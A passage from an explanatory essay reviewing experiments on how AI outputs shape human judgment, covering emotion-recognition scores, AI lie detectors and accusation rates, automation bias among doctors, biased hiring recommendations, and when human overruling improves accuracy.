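A third study tested whether very positive scores could make a neutral person seem more positive. Seventeen students watched a mock job interview and rated the interviewer 4.6 on average. When they watched it again with very positive scores, their ratings went up. But all 17 saw the positive scores, so the interviewer may have seemed friendlier just because they were watching for the second time.

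These experiments show that the score changed students' answers, and they provide weak evidence that it also changed students' perception. The score described only the person's emotions, but ratings of the person's words and actions moved in the same direction. Students couldn't have copied those ratings from the screen, but they might have adjusted them for consistency, since it would be odd to call a speaker very angry and her words mild. Futami and colleagues describe the change as unconscious, but they report no test of whether students noticed the influence.

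It's hard to tell how large or reliable the effects are. The paper gives no standard effect sizes, and its statistical tests seem to treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In one study, 44 students answered three questions after each of two viewings, giving 264 ratings, and the tests assume about that many independent observations. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of ratings from different people. The difference between the groups was much clearer for the runner than for the politician, but each study used a single video and a small number of students in their early twenties.

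### When the score has a stronger pull

Both the politician and the runner showed their feelings fairly openly. A score might have more effect when the target is harder to read, and *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency* (Rhue, 2024) found some support for this. Rhue gave people commercial emotion software's scores for photographs, then had them score the emotions themselves. Their scores moved towards the software's, as anchoring would predict, but moved less for emotions that were easier to recognize.

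The label would then matter least to the agent when a customer is shouting and most when a customer is merely curt. The software is probably also most likely to misread the curt customers.

But people don't always resist bad advice on easy tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis. They could do the task well alone, and the AI's errors were noticeable, but they still copied its bias, even after they stopped working with it. So how easy a task is may matter less than whether people expect the AI to be more accurate than they are.

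Rhue also tested whether people could correct for software that treats demographic groups unequally. She gave participants measures of how fair the software's scoring was. To use these measures well, they would have had to discount only the unfair scores. If the software exaggerated anger in one group's faces, for example, they should have discounted its anger scores for that group and kept relying on its other scores.

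Rhue found no evidence that they did this. The information's effects varied by emotion, and some evidence suggested that it made people's labels match the expressions in the photographs less well. Perhaps this isn't surprising, since learning that a system is unfair on average doesn't tell people whether its score for a particular face is wrong. An agent who read that the software overestimates anger in some accents would face the same problem on every call.

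### Does it help to know how often the machine is wrong?

An earlier study by the same researcher seems more encouraging. In *Beauty's in the AI of the Beholder*, Rhue (2019) asked online workers to rate the beauty or guess the age of Miss America contestants in 26 photographs, with or without a score from Face++, a commercial face-analysis program. She chose beauty because it has no correct answer and age because it has one; emotion falls somewhere in between.

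Workers gave an average beauty rating of 70.5 out of 100 without the program's score and 73.9 with it, which was closer to the program's average of 80.1. In her main analysis, Rhue found no reliable anchoring for age, and she concluded that people are more easily swayed when there is no correct answer. But workers' age guesses were on average 6.3 years away from the program's when they couldn't see its guess and 3.9 years away when they could, which looks a lot like anchoring.

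The program's beauty scores may also have passed a bias against darker skin on to workers. When workers didn't see the program's score, their ratings had no reliable relationship to skin tone, but when they saw it, they rated women with darker skin lower, as the program tended to do. The evidence that the program was biased was weak, though, because there were only 26 photographs.

For age, Rhue told some workers how large the program's average error was. She reports that this reduced their own errors by 2.4 years, but that figure applies only to photographs on which the program made no error. In her model, the benefit shrank by about 0.22 years for each year the program was off, so it disappeared when the program was off by 11 years. At the program's average error of 9.6 years, the benefit was about 0.3 years. A simpler analysis without this adjustment found no reliable benefit.

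Rhue cautions that the information doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, so the 2019 result is a weaker exception to the 2024 one than it first appears. Its small benefit also depended on an error rate that Rhue could calculate only because she knew the women's ages, and a call centre has no equivalent record.

### Follow-up studies and real conversations

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the face experiment by late 2026. Collins worries in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that many studies in this field cost too much to repeat, but cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle here, because the experiment ran online with 50 people per group and Glickman and Sharot have made their data public. For now, the 6.4-point drift comes from a single group of 50, although the same researchers found similar learning with the dots.

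*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, the closest follow-up, reports four experiments on first impressions. Participants chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone, then with two traits highlighted by a simulated AI. The researchers knew how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so they could make the suggestions reinforce or challenge stereotypes. As the title indicates, the suggestions could amplify or reverse participants' stereotyping. This fits the finding from the dots experiment that an AI can improve people's judgment as well as worsen it. But participants saw the suggestions while judging the new faces, so changed answers in that phase don't show that anyone had learned a habit.

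There also seem to be no experiments that show people emotion labels during a live conversation and measure the effect on their judgment. The effect could be weaker or stronger than in the laboratory. A wrong label might do less harm than it does beside a silent photograph, because a customer service agent hears what the customer says and the customer can correct a misunderstanding. But an agent who is talking, typing and looking up an account has little attention left to question the label.

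The closest evidence so far comes from interviews. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports on people who had asked an AI to help them understand partners and parents. About half said it had little or no effect on their relationships. The other half found it helpful, and several said it had given them a different view of a conflict. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they had learned to communicate well on their own.

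If they are right, they learned a useful habit. But the people who worked with the biased dot algorithm didn't notice how much it had affected them, and someone who asks a chatbot about a partner may not notice either. The half who reported little effect could be wrong for the same reason.

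## Does an AI lie detector make people readier to accuse?

Wrongly calling a customer a liar is harder to take back than wrongly thinking they are angry, which an agent can put right with an apology. If the screen showed "lie" while a customer described a stolen phone, the agent might stop assuming, as they usually would, that the customer is honest. Von Schenk and colleagues tested what people do with such a verdict in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*.

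The researchers first collected statements from 986 people. Each person described something they planned to do that weekend, then wrote a false account of someone else's plan, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed it. The true and false statements were hard to tell apart. One true statement about building a computer listed the parts on order, while a false one mentioned a new side job making images for architects. After discarding poor answers, the researchers trained a text classifier on the remaining 1,536 statements. It was right 67% of the time when tested on statements it hadn't seen in training.

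Next, 2,040 judges each read one statement and decided whether it was true or false. They knew that half the statements were lies, and they earned 50p for a right answer. An accusation cost the writer £2, whether or not it was correct. The researchers split the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no detector, and another always saw the detector's verdict, either "true statement" or "false statement". The other two groups could choose to buy the verdict for 5p, but the researchers blocked every purchase in one of them and refunded the money.

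Each group judged 255 lies and 255 true statements. The counts below follow from the error rates in von Schenk and colleagues' supplement.

| | Accusation rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Verdict for sale, but blocked | 23% | 55 | 63 | 48% |

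The detector did make people readier to accuse. But when everyone saw its verdict, nearly all the extra accusations were correct. Judges caught 54 more lies and accused only three more honest writers. Judges without a detector had missed 215 of the 255 lies, so there were many left to catch.

The headline of Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds* better fits the group that could buy the detector's verdict. That group made 43 more correct accusations and 21 more false ones than the group with no detector, though the gap in false accusations was only slightly bigger than chance would easily produce. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes a similar trade-off in an earlier pilot. Among people who used the detector, false accusations rose by 18 percentage points, and the chance of a lie going undetected fell by 36.

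### People who ask for the verdict

Only 31% of the judges who had the option to buy the AI's verdict did so. When the verdict was "false statement", 85% of these buyers accused the writer of lying, compared with 40% of the judges who were shown that verdict without asking for it.

Receiving the lie detector's verdict made buyers readier to accuse, even if suspicious people may also be more likely to buy it. Members of the blocked group made the same choice under the same instructions but then had to judge alone. Those who had tried to buy the verdict accused 28% of writers, whereas buyers who received it accused 58%. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the would-be buyers in the blocked group should have been much like the buyers who received the verdict.

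Would-be buyers in the blocked group accused a little more often than the people who hadn't asked (28% against 21%). Von Schenk and colleagues reasonably see no strong evidence of a difference, but the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to about 15 points, so buyers may have been slightly more suspicious to begin with.

Buyers followed a "lie" verdict twice as often as people who saw it for free, and the blocked group's results can't explain why. Buyers had chosen to ask for the verdict, so they were probably the people who trusted the detector most. They had also paid for it, and may have felt committed to using it.

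The researchers favour the first explanation. They suppose that about 30% of the judges who always saw the verdict would have bought it if they'd had to, and that these people accused about 60% of the time, as real buyers did. The other 70% must then have accused about 20% of the time to produce the group's overall rate. People without a detector accuse at the same rate, so these judges would have been ignoring the verdict completely. The same reasoning gives a similar result for each verdict separately. Judges who wouldn't have bought the verdict would have accused about 20% of writers after a "lie" verdict and 16% after a "true" one.

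However, the calculation assumes that would-be buyers follow a free verdict as closely as one they have paid for, and whether they do is part of the question. If paying makes people more committed to the verdict, would-be buyers followed the free one less closely than the calculation assumes, and everyone else must have followed it more closely. Researchers could test this by asking all the judges whether they want the verdict, then giving it free to a random half of those who say yes and a random half of those who say no.

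If a company flagged suspected lies on every agent's screen and von Schenk and colleagues are right, most agents would ignore the flags and a minority would follow them almost every time. A customer's treatment would therefore depend heavily on which agent answered the phone.

Buying was a good deal, because it cost 5p and raised the chance of a right answer from 50% to 67%, which adds about 8p to the expected value of a 50p bonus. Two-thirds of the judges still declined. The researchers had called the detector "state-of-the-art" but hadn't told the judges how accurate it was, and judges were more likely to buy if they believed it was better than the average person.

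### Agreement and influence

Judges who always saw the detector's verdict agreed with 87% of the "true" verdicts and only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people follow a detector more readily when they don't have to accuse anyone. But agreement is a poor measure of influence here, because judges without a detector believed 81% of the statements and so would have agreed with most of the "true" verdicts anyway.

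Judges who had no detector accused writers of lying 19% of the time. A "lie" verdict raised that rate by 21 points, while a "true" verdict lowered it by only six. The "lie" verdict therefore seems to have had more influence, although people agreed with it less often. This comparison assumes that unaided judges would have accused flagged and unflagged writers at about the same rate, which is plausible because they couldn't tell lies from truths.

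The judges also had decent reasons to hesitate before following a "lie" verdict. These verdicts were right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for "true" verdicts. Following a "lie" verdict added about 13p to a judge's expected bonus and took £2 from a stranger. Some of the judges who declined to accuse may have been acting out of generosity rather than gullibility, and the experiment can't separate the two.

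### When the detector shows how sure it is

A real detector might show a score instead of a plain verdict. Loconte and colleagues gave 373 judges ten statements each, about events such as operations and car accidents, with scores from a fictitious AI model. About half the judges saw scores from a model that was right 89% of the time, and the rest saw scores from one that was right 54% of the time. Judges saw the model's score on one slider and gave their own answer on another. They earned nothing for being right, and an accusation had no consequences for the writer.

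On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), judges' final ratings were about 8 points higher than the accurate model's scores when it was least confident that a statement was a lie, and 26 points higher when it was most confident. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, describes this as distrust that grows with the system's certainty. Loconte and colleagues also describe people rejecting confident accusations.

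The gap between a judge's rating and the model's score can grow without the judge trusting the model any less. Suppose a judge starts at 50 and always moves halfway to the model's score. A score of 40 brings the judge to 45, five points away from it, and a score of 0 brings them to 25, which is 25 points away. The judge trusted both scores equally, and the score of 0, the more confident accusation, made them more suspicious.

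The study's supplement gives the average distance at each confidence level, so we can check whether real judges behaved like this. The table covers the accurate model's "lie" verdicts. It uses the midpoint of each range as the model's score, so the final answers are estimates.

| Model's confidence | Model's score | Average distance | Judges' final answer | Simple averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
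| Indecisive | 45.0 | +7.9 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| Poorly confident | 35.5 | +11.6 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| Moderately confident | 25.5 | +14.9 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| Confident | 15.5 | +25.2 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| Very confident | 5.0 | +26.4 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

Judges' answers became more suspicious as the model became more confident, falling from about 53 to 31. The last column shows an imaginary judge who starts at 66, leaning towards belief, and always moves 56% of the way to the model's score:

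Final answer = 0.44 × 66 + 0.56 × model's score

This rule comes within about four points of the average answer at every confidence level, for both "true" and "lie" verdicts. Nearly all of the confidence effect could therefore come from people giving the model a fairly constant weight. The averages can't show whether each judge moved about halfway toward the score, or whether some accepted it and others ignored it.

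Across both models, judges ended an average of 19 points away from "lie" scores but only 5 points away from "true" ones. Moving halfway toward each score from 50 would have left them equally far from both. Starting at 66 explains the difference, because 66 is much further from a confident "lie" than from a confident "true". Loconte and colleagues suggest that this lean reflects people's usual presumption of honesty and the social consequences of false accusations. The writers in their experiment had nothing to lose, so any concern about those consequences must have been a habit that judges brought with them.

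Under the best-fitting rule, judges moved 36% of the way to the score of the model that was right 54% of the time. They rightly gave it less weight than the accurate model, but that is still a lot for a model that barely beats chance.

The judges may have erred most on the model's hesitant verdicts. The researchers set the model's confidence at random, so its least confident "lie" verdicts were as likely to be right as its most confident ones. Yet when the model hesitantly called a statement a lie, the judges' average answer was slightly on the truthful side. They couldn't have known that the confidence was meaningless, and with most detectors it would be sensible to give a hesitant verdict less weight. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that low confidence led people to reject even accurate suggestions from an AI. That fits the idea that the judges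 gave hesitant verdicts too little weight better than the idea that people are generally averse to confidence.

The strongest evidence that judges made the accurate model's results worse is the fall in AUC, from 0.90 for the model alone to 0.76 for judges who used it. Judges could not have caused this fall by being equally inclined to believe every statement, or by moving a fixed fraction of the way to the model's score, because AUC depends only on how the statements are ranked and neither habit changes the ranking. The loss must have come from judges' own opinions, which varied between statements but did little to help them spot lies. Judges with the weaker model scored 0.57, against 0.54 for the model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

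### When judges ignore the machine altogether

*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) found a much larger loss. The researchers collected true and false statements about people's plans for the coming week and trained a classifier that was right 69% of the time on new statements. Then 586 judges rated the statements on a slider from truthful to deceptive, earning 25p for each correct judgment. One group started with the slider in the middle. Two other groups started with it at the classifier's score; one could move it anywhere, and the other by no more than ten points.

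Judges who could move the slider anywhere were right only 51% of the time, about the same as the 50% for judges who never saw a score. They recognised 25% of the lies, compared with 76% for the classifier. Their answers matched the classifier's verdicts 47% of the time, the same rate as for people who hadn't seen those verdicts, so the score had no visible influence even though the slider started there.

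Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the judges' poor performance to a bias towards belief, partly because judges moved false statements towards "truthful" almost twice as far as true ones. But judges who ignored the slider's starting position would produce the same pattern, since the slider generally started further towards "deceptive" for false statements. And a bias towards belief would reduce the number of accusations without removing the classifier's ability to rank statements. The classifier's AUC was 0.75 and the judges' was 0.49, about chance, so the judges had replaced its information with their own guesses.

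The ten-point limit raised accuracy to 67%, but this is weak evidence about people's judgment. For almost half the statements, the classifier's score was more than ten points from the middle, so judges couldn't reverse its verdict. On the rest, judges were right 59% of the time, compared with 62% for the classifier alone. The limit mainly kept people from making the classifier's verdicts less accurate, and didn't help them correct its mistakes.

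### How far the studies conflict

| | Von Schenk and colleagues | Kleinberg and Verschuere | Loconte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges saw | A plain verdict | A score | A score, with the model's accuracy |
| How they answered | True or false | Slider | Slider |
| Pay for a right answer | 50p | 25p | None |
| Cost to an accused writer | £2 | None reported | None |
| Choice about seeing the verdict | In two of four groups | No | No |
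| Unaided judges | 46% right | 50% right | Not tested |
| Machine alone | 67% right | 69% right | AUC 0.90 (accurate model) |
| Judges shown the machine's answer | 56% right | 51% right | AUC 0.76 (accurate model) |

The first and third studies seem to conflict largely because they use different baselines. Von Schenk and colleagues measured how far judges moved from the position of people without a detector, while Loconte and colleagues measured how far short of the model's score judges stopped. If someone moves from 66 to 41 after seeing a score of 16, the first measure shows influence and the second shows resistance. Both results are consistent with people moving part of the way toward the model's score.

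Kleinberg and Verschuere's result is harder to reconcile with the others, because their judges' readiness to accuse didn't seem to change at all. Payment probably isn't the reason, since Kleinberg and Verschuere paid for accuracy and Loconte and colleagues didn't. The cost to writers doesn't seem decisive either, because Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided judges accused about 23% of writers, close to the 19% in the experiment where each accusation cost someone £2. That comparison is rough, because Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged several judges' ratings of each statement before deciding whether it counted as an accusation.

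The way the machine's answer was presented seems a better explanation. More than half of Kleinberg and Verschuere's scores were within ten points of the middle, so judges often saw a score that barely favored either answer, and they had no accuracy figure for the machine. Von Schenk and colleagues' judges saw the same definite words whether the classifier's confidence was high or low. Loconte and colleagues' judges knew how accurate the model was. None of the three experiments compared plain verdicts with scores, so this explanation remains a guess.

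The type of answer also affects what researchers can detect. A judge using a slider can report being somewhat more suspicious without making an accusation, but when the only choices are "true" and "false", a change in suspicion shows only if the judge switches answers. An agent deciding whether to pay a claim faces a similar two-way choice, unless they can ask for more documents before deciding.

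People aren't always reluctant to endorse a harsh verdict. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions if they thought an AI had made them. But a low grade doesn't accuse a student of dishonesty, so the reluctance in the lie-detection studies may be specific to calling someone a liar.

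### How much a flag should count

All the figures for von Schenk and colleagues' detector come from a set in which half the statements were lies. An insurer's customers may lie less often. The detector caught 81% of lies and wrongly flagged 47% of true statements. If those rates stayed the same, it would perform as follows on 1,000 statements.

| | Half are lies | One in twenty is a lie |
|---|---|---|
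| Lies | 500 | 50 |
| Lies flagged | 404 | 40 |
| True statements flagged | 235 | 447 |
| Flags that are correct | 63% | 8% |

Dividing 81% by 47% shows that a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by about 1.7. If half of all statements are lies, a flagged statement has a 63% chance of being a lie. If one in twenty is a lie, that chance is 8%. More than about 37% of statements would have to be lies for most of this detector's flags to be correct.

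How people use the detector would then matter much more than it did in the experiment. Among 950 honest writers, judges with no detector would falsely accuse about 216 if they behaved as they did in the study, and judges who always saw its verdict would accuse about 227. Judges who followed it as closely as the buyers did would accuse about 408. People who knew that lies were rare would presumably accuse less often. But a busy agent may not know the base rate, and a screen that flags almost half of all callers would make lying look far more common than it is.

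If one in twenty statements is a lie and a detector catches 81% of lies, it can wrongly flag only about 4% of true statements if about half of its accusations are to be right. Current systems don't seem close to that. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports that text classifiers can beat people, but rarely by enough to replace them. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that AI models given personas were often better at recognising lies than truths. A tendency to see lies too readily does more damage than the opposite tendency when nearly everyone is honest.

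### Who answers for the accusation

In *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) argue that people normally hold back from accusing others of lying because a false accusation harms the accuser as well as the accused. A detector could weaken that restraint by letting the accuser shift responsibility to the machine.

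The idea is plausible, but their experiment provides little direct support for it. The researchers didn't ask judges who was responsible for an accusation. They did ask how guilty judges would feel about making a wrong one, and the answers had no clear relationship to whether judges tried to buy the verdict. If buyers had mainly wanted an excuse, the people most prone to guilt should have been keener to buy. The researchers conclude that a wish to be accurate also played a part. Still, the judges were anonymous and would never meet the writers, so they needed an excuse less than an agent on the phone with a customer would.

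An excuse also has to convince other people. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using imagined mistakes in bank lending, such as discrimination against loan applicants. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people read about an employee who had worked with either an AI or another person, without learning whether the employee or the partner had caused the mistake. They rated the employee as more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This happened even when participants imagined being the employee, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use AI to escape blame. The data supported the explanation that people saw the AI as having less freedom to act differently.

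Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* seems to suggest the opposite. It describes a study in which participants held a driver's AI assistant partly responsible for what happened, even though they insisted it was only a tool. But that study compared the AI with an ordinary navigation instrument, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI with a human colleague. An AI could easily attract more blame than an instrument and less than a colleague. An agent who switches from checking suspicious claims with a co-worker to checking them with a detector might therefore get more of the blame for a false accusation. The agent could still expect the detector to protect them, and that expectation would influence whether they accuse.

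*Building trust by tearing others down* (2020) argues that accusing someone can make the accuser seem more trustworthy, because it shows high ethical standards and a willingness to risk retaliation or a damaged reputation. Vanderbilt University's *How making an accusation makes you seem more trustworthy* (2019) limits the finding to common business misconduct and warns against applying it to whistleblowing or to wrongs done to the accuser. On this account, the credit depends on the accuser taking a risk. An agent who just repeats what the screen showed risks less, so colleagues may give them less credit.

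## Why do people follow some machine advice and overrule the rest?

Pilots, doctors and recruiters also get machine advice that they are free to overrule. Experiments on these jobs show more clearly when people accept a machine's answer, when they reject it, and whether rejecting it helps.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation, as the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in simulated cockpits. Their participants had an automated aid that was usually right, along with other instruments they could check. Sometimes they followed the aid's wrong advice even though the other instruments contradicted it (an error of commission), and sometimes they missed a problem because the aid hadn't alerted them to it (an error of omission).

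*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to therapy, where a psychologist might adopt an AI's wrong suggestion or fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. A call-centre agent makes an error of commission if they soothe a hurried customer because the screen shows "angry". The agent makes an error of omission if the screen shows nothing and they fail to notice that a quiet customer is deciding to close their account.

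Relying on an aid is often reasonable, because checking takes effort and a good aid is usually right. The harm appears only when the aid fails, and by then the person may be out of practice at looking for themselves. Most recent experiments give people advice on every case, so we learn much more from them about errors of commission (following wrong advice) than errors of omission (missing something because the aid didn't flag it).

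### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Radiologists who ignored the suggestions would have had no such gap, but the gap overstates the harm of wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of right advice.

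*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

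According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot fully protected them from flawed advice. Because every doctor had access to AI, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

An earlier trial found the opposite problem, with doctors getting little from an aid that could have helped them a lot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher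 than the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors with access may have distrusted its answers or asked it poor questions.

### When the advice shapes the evidence

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors correct a bad aid once they see its results. Each of 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients, half labelled as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, supposedly by an AI. After seeing a patient's label, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

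The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Because the doctors followed the labels, they produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the others, because fewer of them got the drug. A doctor who compared only the patients they had treated would have found no difference between the groups. Someone who just remembered more recoveries in the "highly sensitive" group would conclude that the AI was right. A call-centre agent could be misled in the same way if they offered refunds only to customers labelled "angry" and then noticed that those customers ended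 their calls happier.

It isn't clear how often this happens in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers also found no differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this strong evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the AI. It is weaker evidence that the AI had no influence, because a doctor could take a wrong suggestion in one case and still write an ordinary-looking note. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doctors behave the same way with real patients as with fictitious ones.

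### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about whether people like advice from algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to stake their bonus on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect they called algorithm appreciation.

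The findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's usually had not. Logg also mainly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from another person, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. So someone could trust a machine more than a colleague and still trust themselves most. The face study, in which participants changed more answers when they thought the advice came from an AI, also compared AI advice with advice from another person.

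Expertise makes people less likely to follow advice, but this doesn't always help them. Logg found that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, experienced doctors were less likely than medical students to be misled by a wrong suggestion about an ear infection, and also less likely to stick to their own wrong answer when the AI was right. Strangely, experts in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it. Experience probably helps when it gives people a good way to check the advice, and does harm when it only makes them confident.

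Whether people follow AI advice also depends on when they see it. The computer scientist Orson Xu and colleagues studied how doctors and lay people use AI to diagnose skin conditions. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming an opinion. He adds in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the easiest to mislead. They need the advice because they can't judge the case well, so they also can't tell when the advice is wrong.

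### When overruling takes effort

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations at once on a task with clear right answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

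Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As Beck and colleagues had predicted, this group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. It also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The researchers present the missed errors as a warning that extra work makes people accept mistakes. But the extra work made people more accepting of the AI's answers in general, and in this task the extra missed errors and the fewer wrong rejections roughly cancelled out.

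Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all right for some participants and all wrong for others, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups treated the rest, although Dietvorst's findings suggest that people who saw the AI fail at the start would trust it less afterwards. This is likely because participants apparently got no feedback, so an error could put them off only if they spotted it. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because effort can't make up for missing knowledge.

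Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. Vinas and colleagues found no such relationship among their doctors, but their sample was much smaller and the task was different. The survey participants could check an emissions figure against the table in front of them, while the doctors could test a label only by tracking outcomes across dozens of patients.

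### Biased advice about job candidates

In hiring, advice can change who gets chosen without any single choice looking wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to screen candidates for jobs such as construction manager and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the two were white.

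Participants first chose without help, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. In some rounds, the recommendations were moderately biased, to a degree based on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. In others, the AI recommended only white candidates or only non-white ones. The table gives the results for high-status jobs; the 1,526 usable rounds cover both status levels.

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
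|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed no clear racial preference on their own, but they reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly. Even those who said the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates.

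Participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations, because the candidates were equally good and following the AI didn't mean choosing someone worse. They were also online volunteers with a time limit, not recruiters who would have to work with the person they chose. A recruiter would probably resist an AI that recommended someone plainly worse. But many hiring decisions are between candidates of similar quality, and a small bias in each could add up to a large difference in who gets interviews. The recruiter wouldn't notice the bias, because choosing two white candidates and one Black candidate is defensible in any one round.

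Employers rely on human review to catch such bias. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues found some sign that people made less stereotyped choices after taking a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically reliable.

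### When a person and a machine beat the machine

Whether it helps to let a person overrule a machine depends on which answers they overrule. For yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the accuracy of the pair is:

Joint accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × s

Here p is the machine's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and s is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects.

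A person can catch half of a machine's mistakes and still make the overall results worse. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a person accepts 90% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the person keeps 81 of the 90 right ones and corrects five of the ten wrong ones. Together they get 86 right, four fewer than the machine alone.

The person overruled the machine 14 times and was right only five times. In general, a person and machine together beat the machine alone on yes-or-no questions only if more than half of the person's overrulings are correct. This gets harder as machines improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to wrongly reject. With this machine, a person who rejects 10% of its right answers would have to catch more than 90% of its errors for the pair to beat it. If the machine were right only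 60% of the time, catching more than 15% would be enough.

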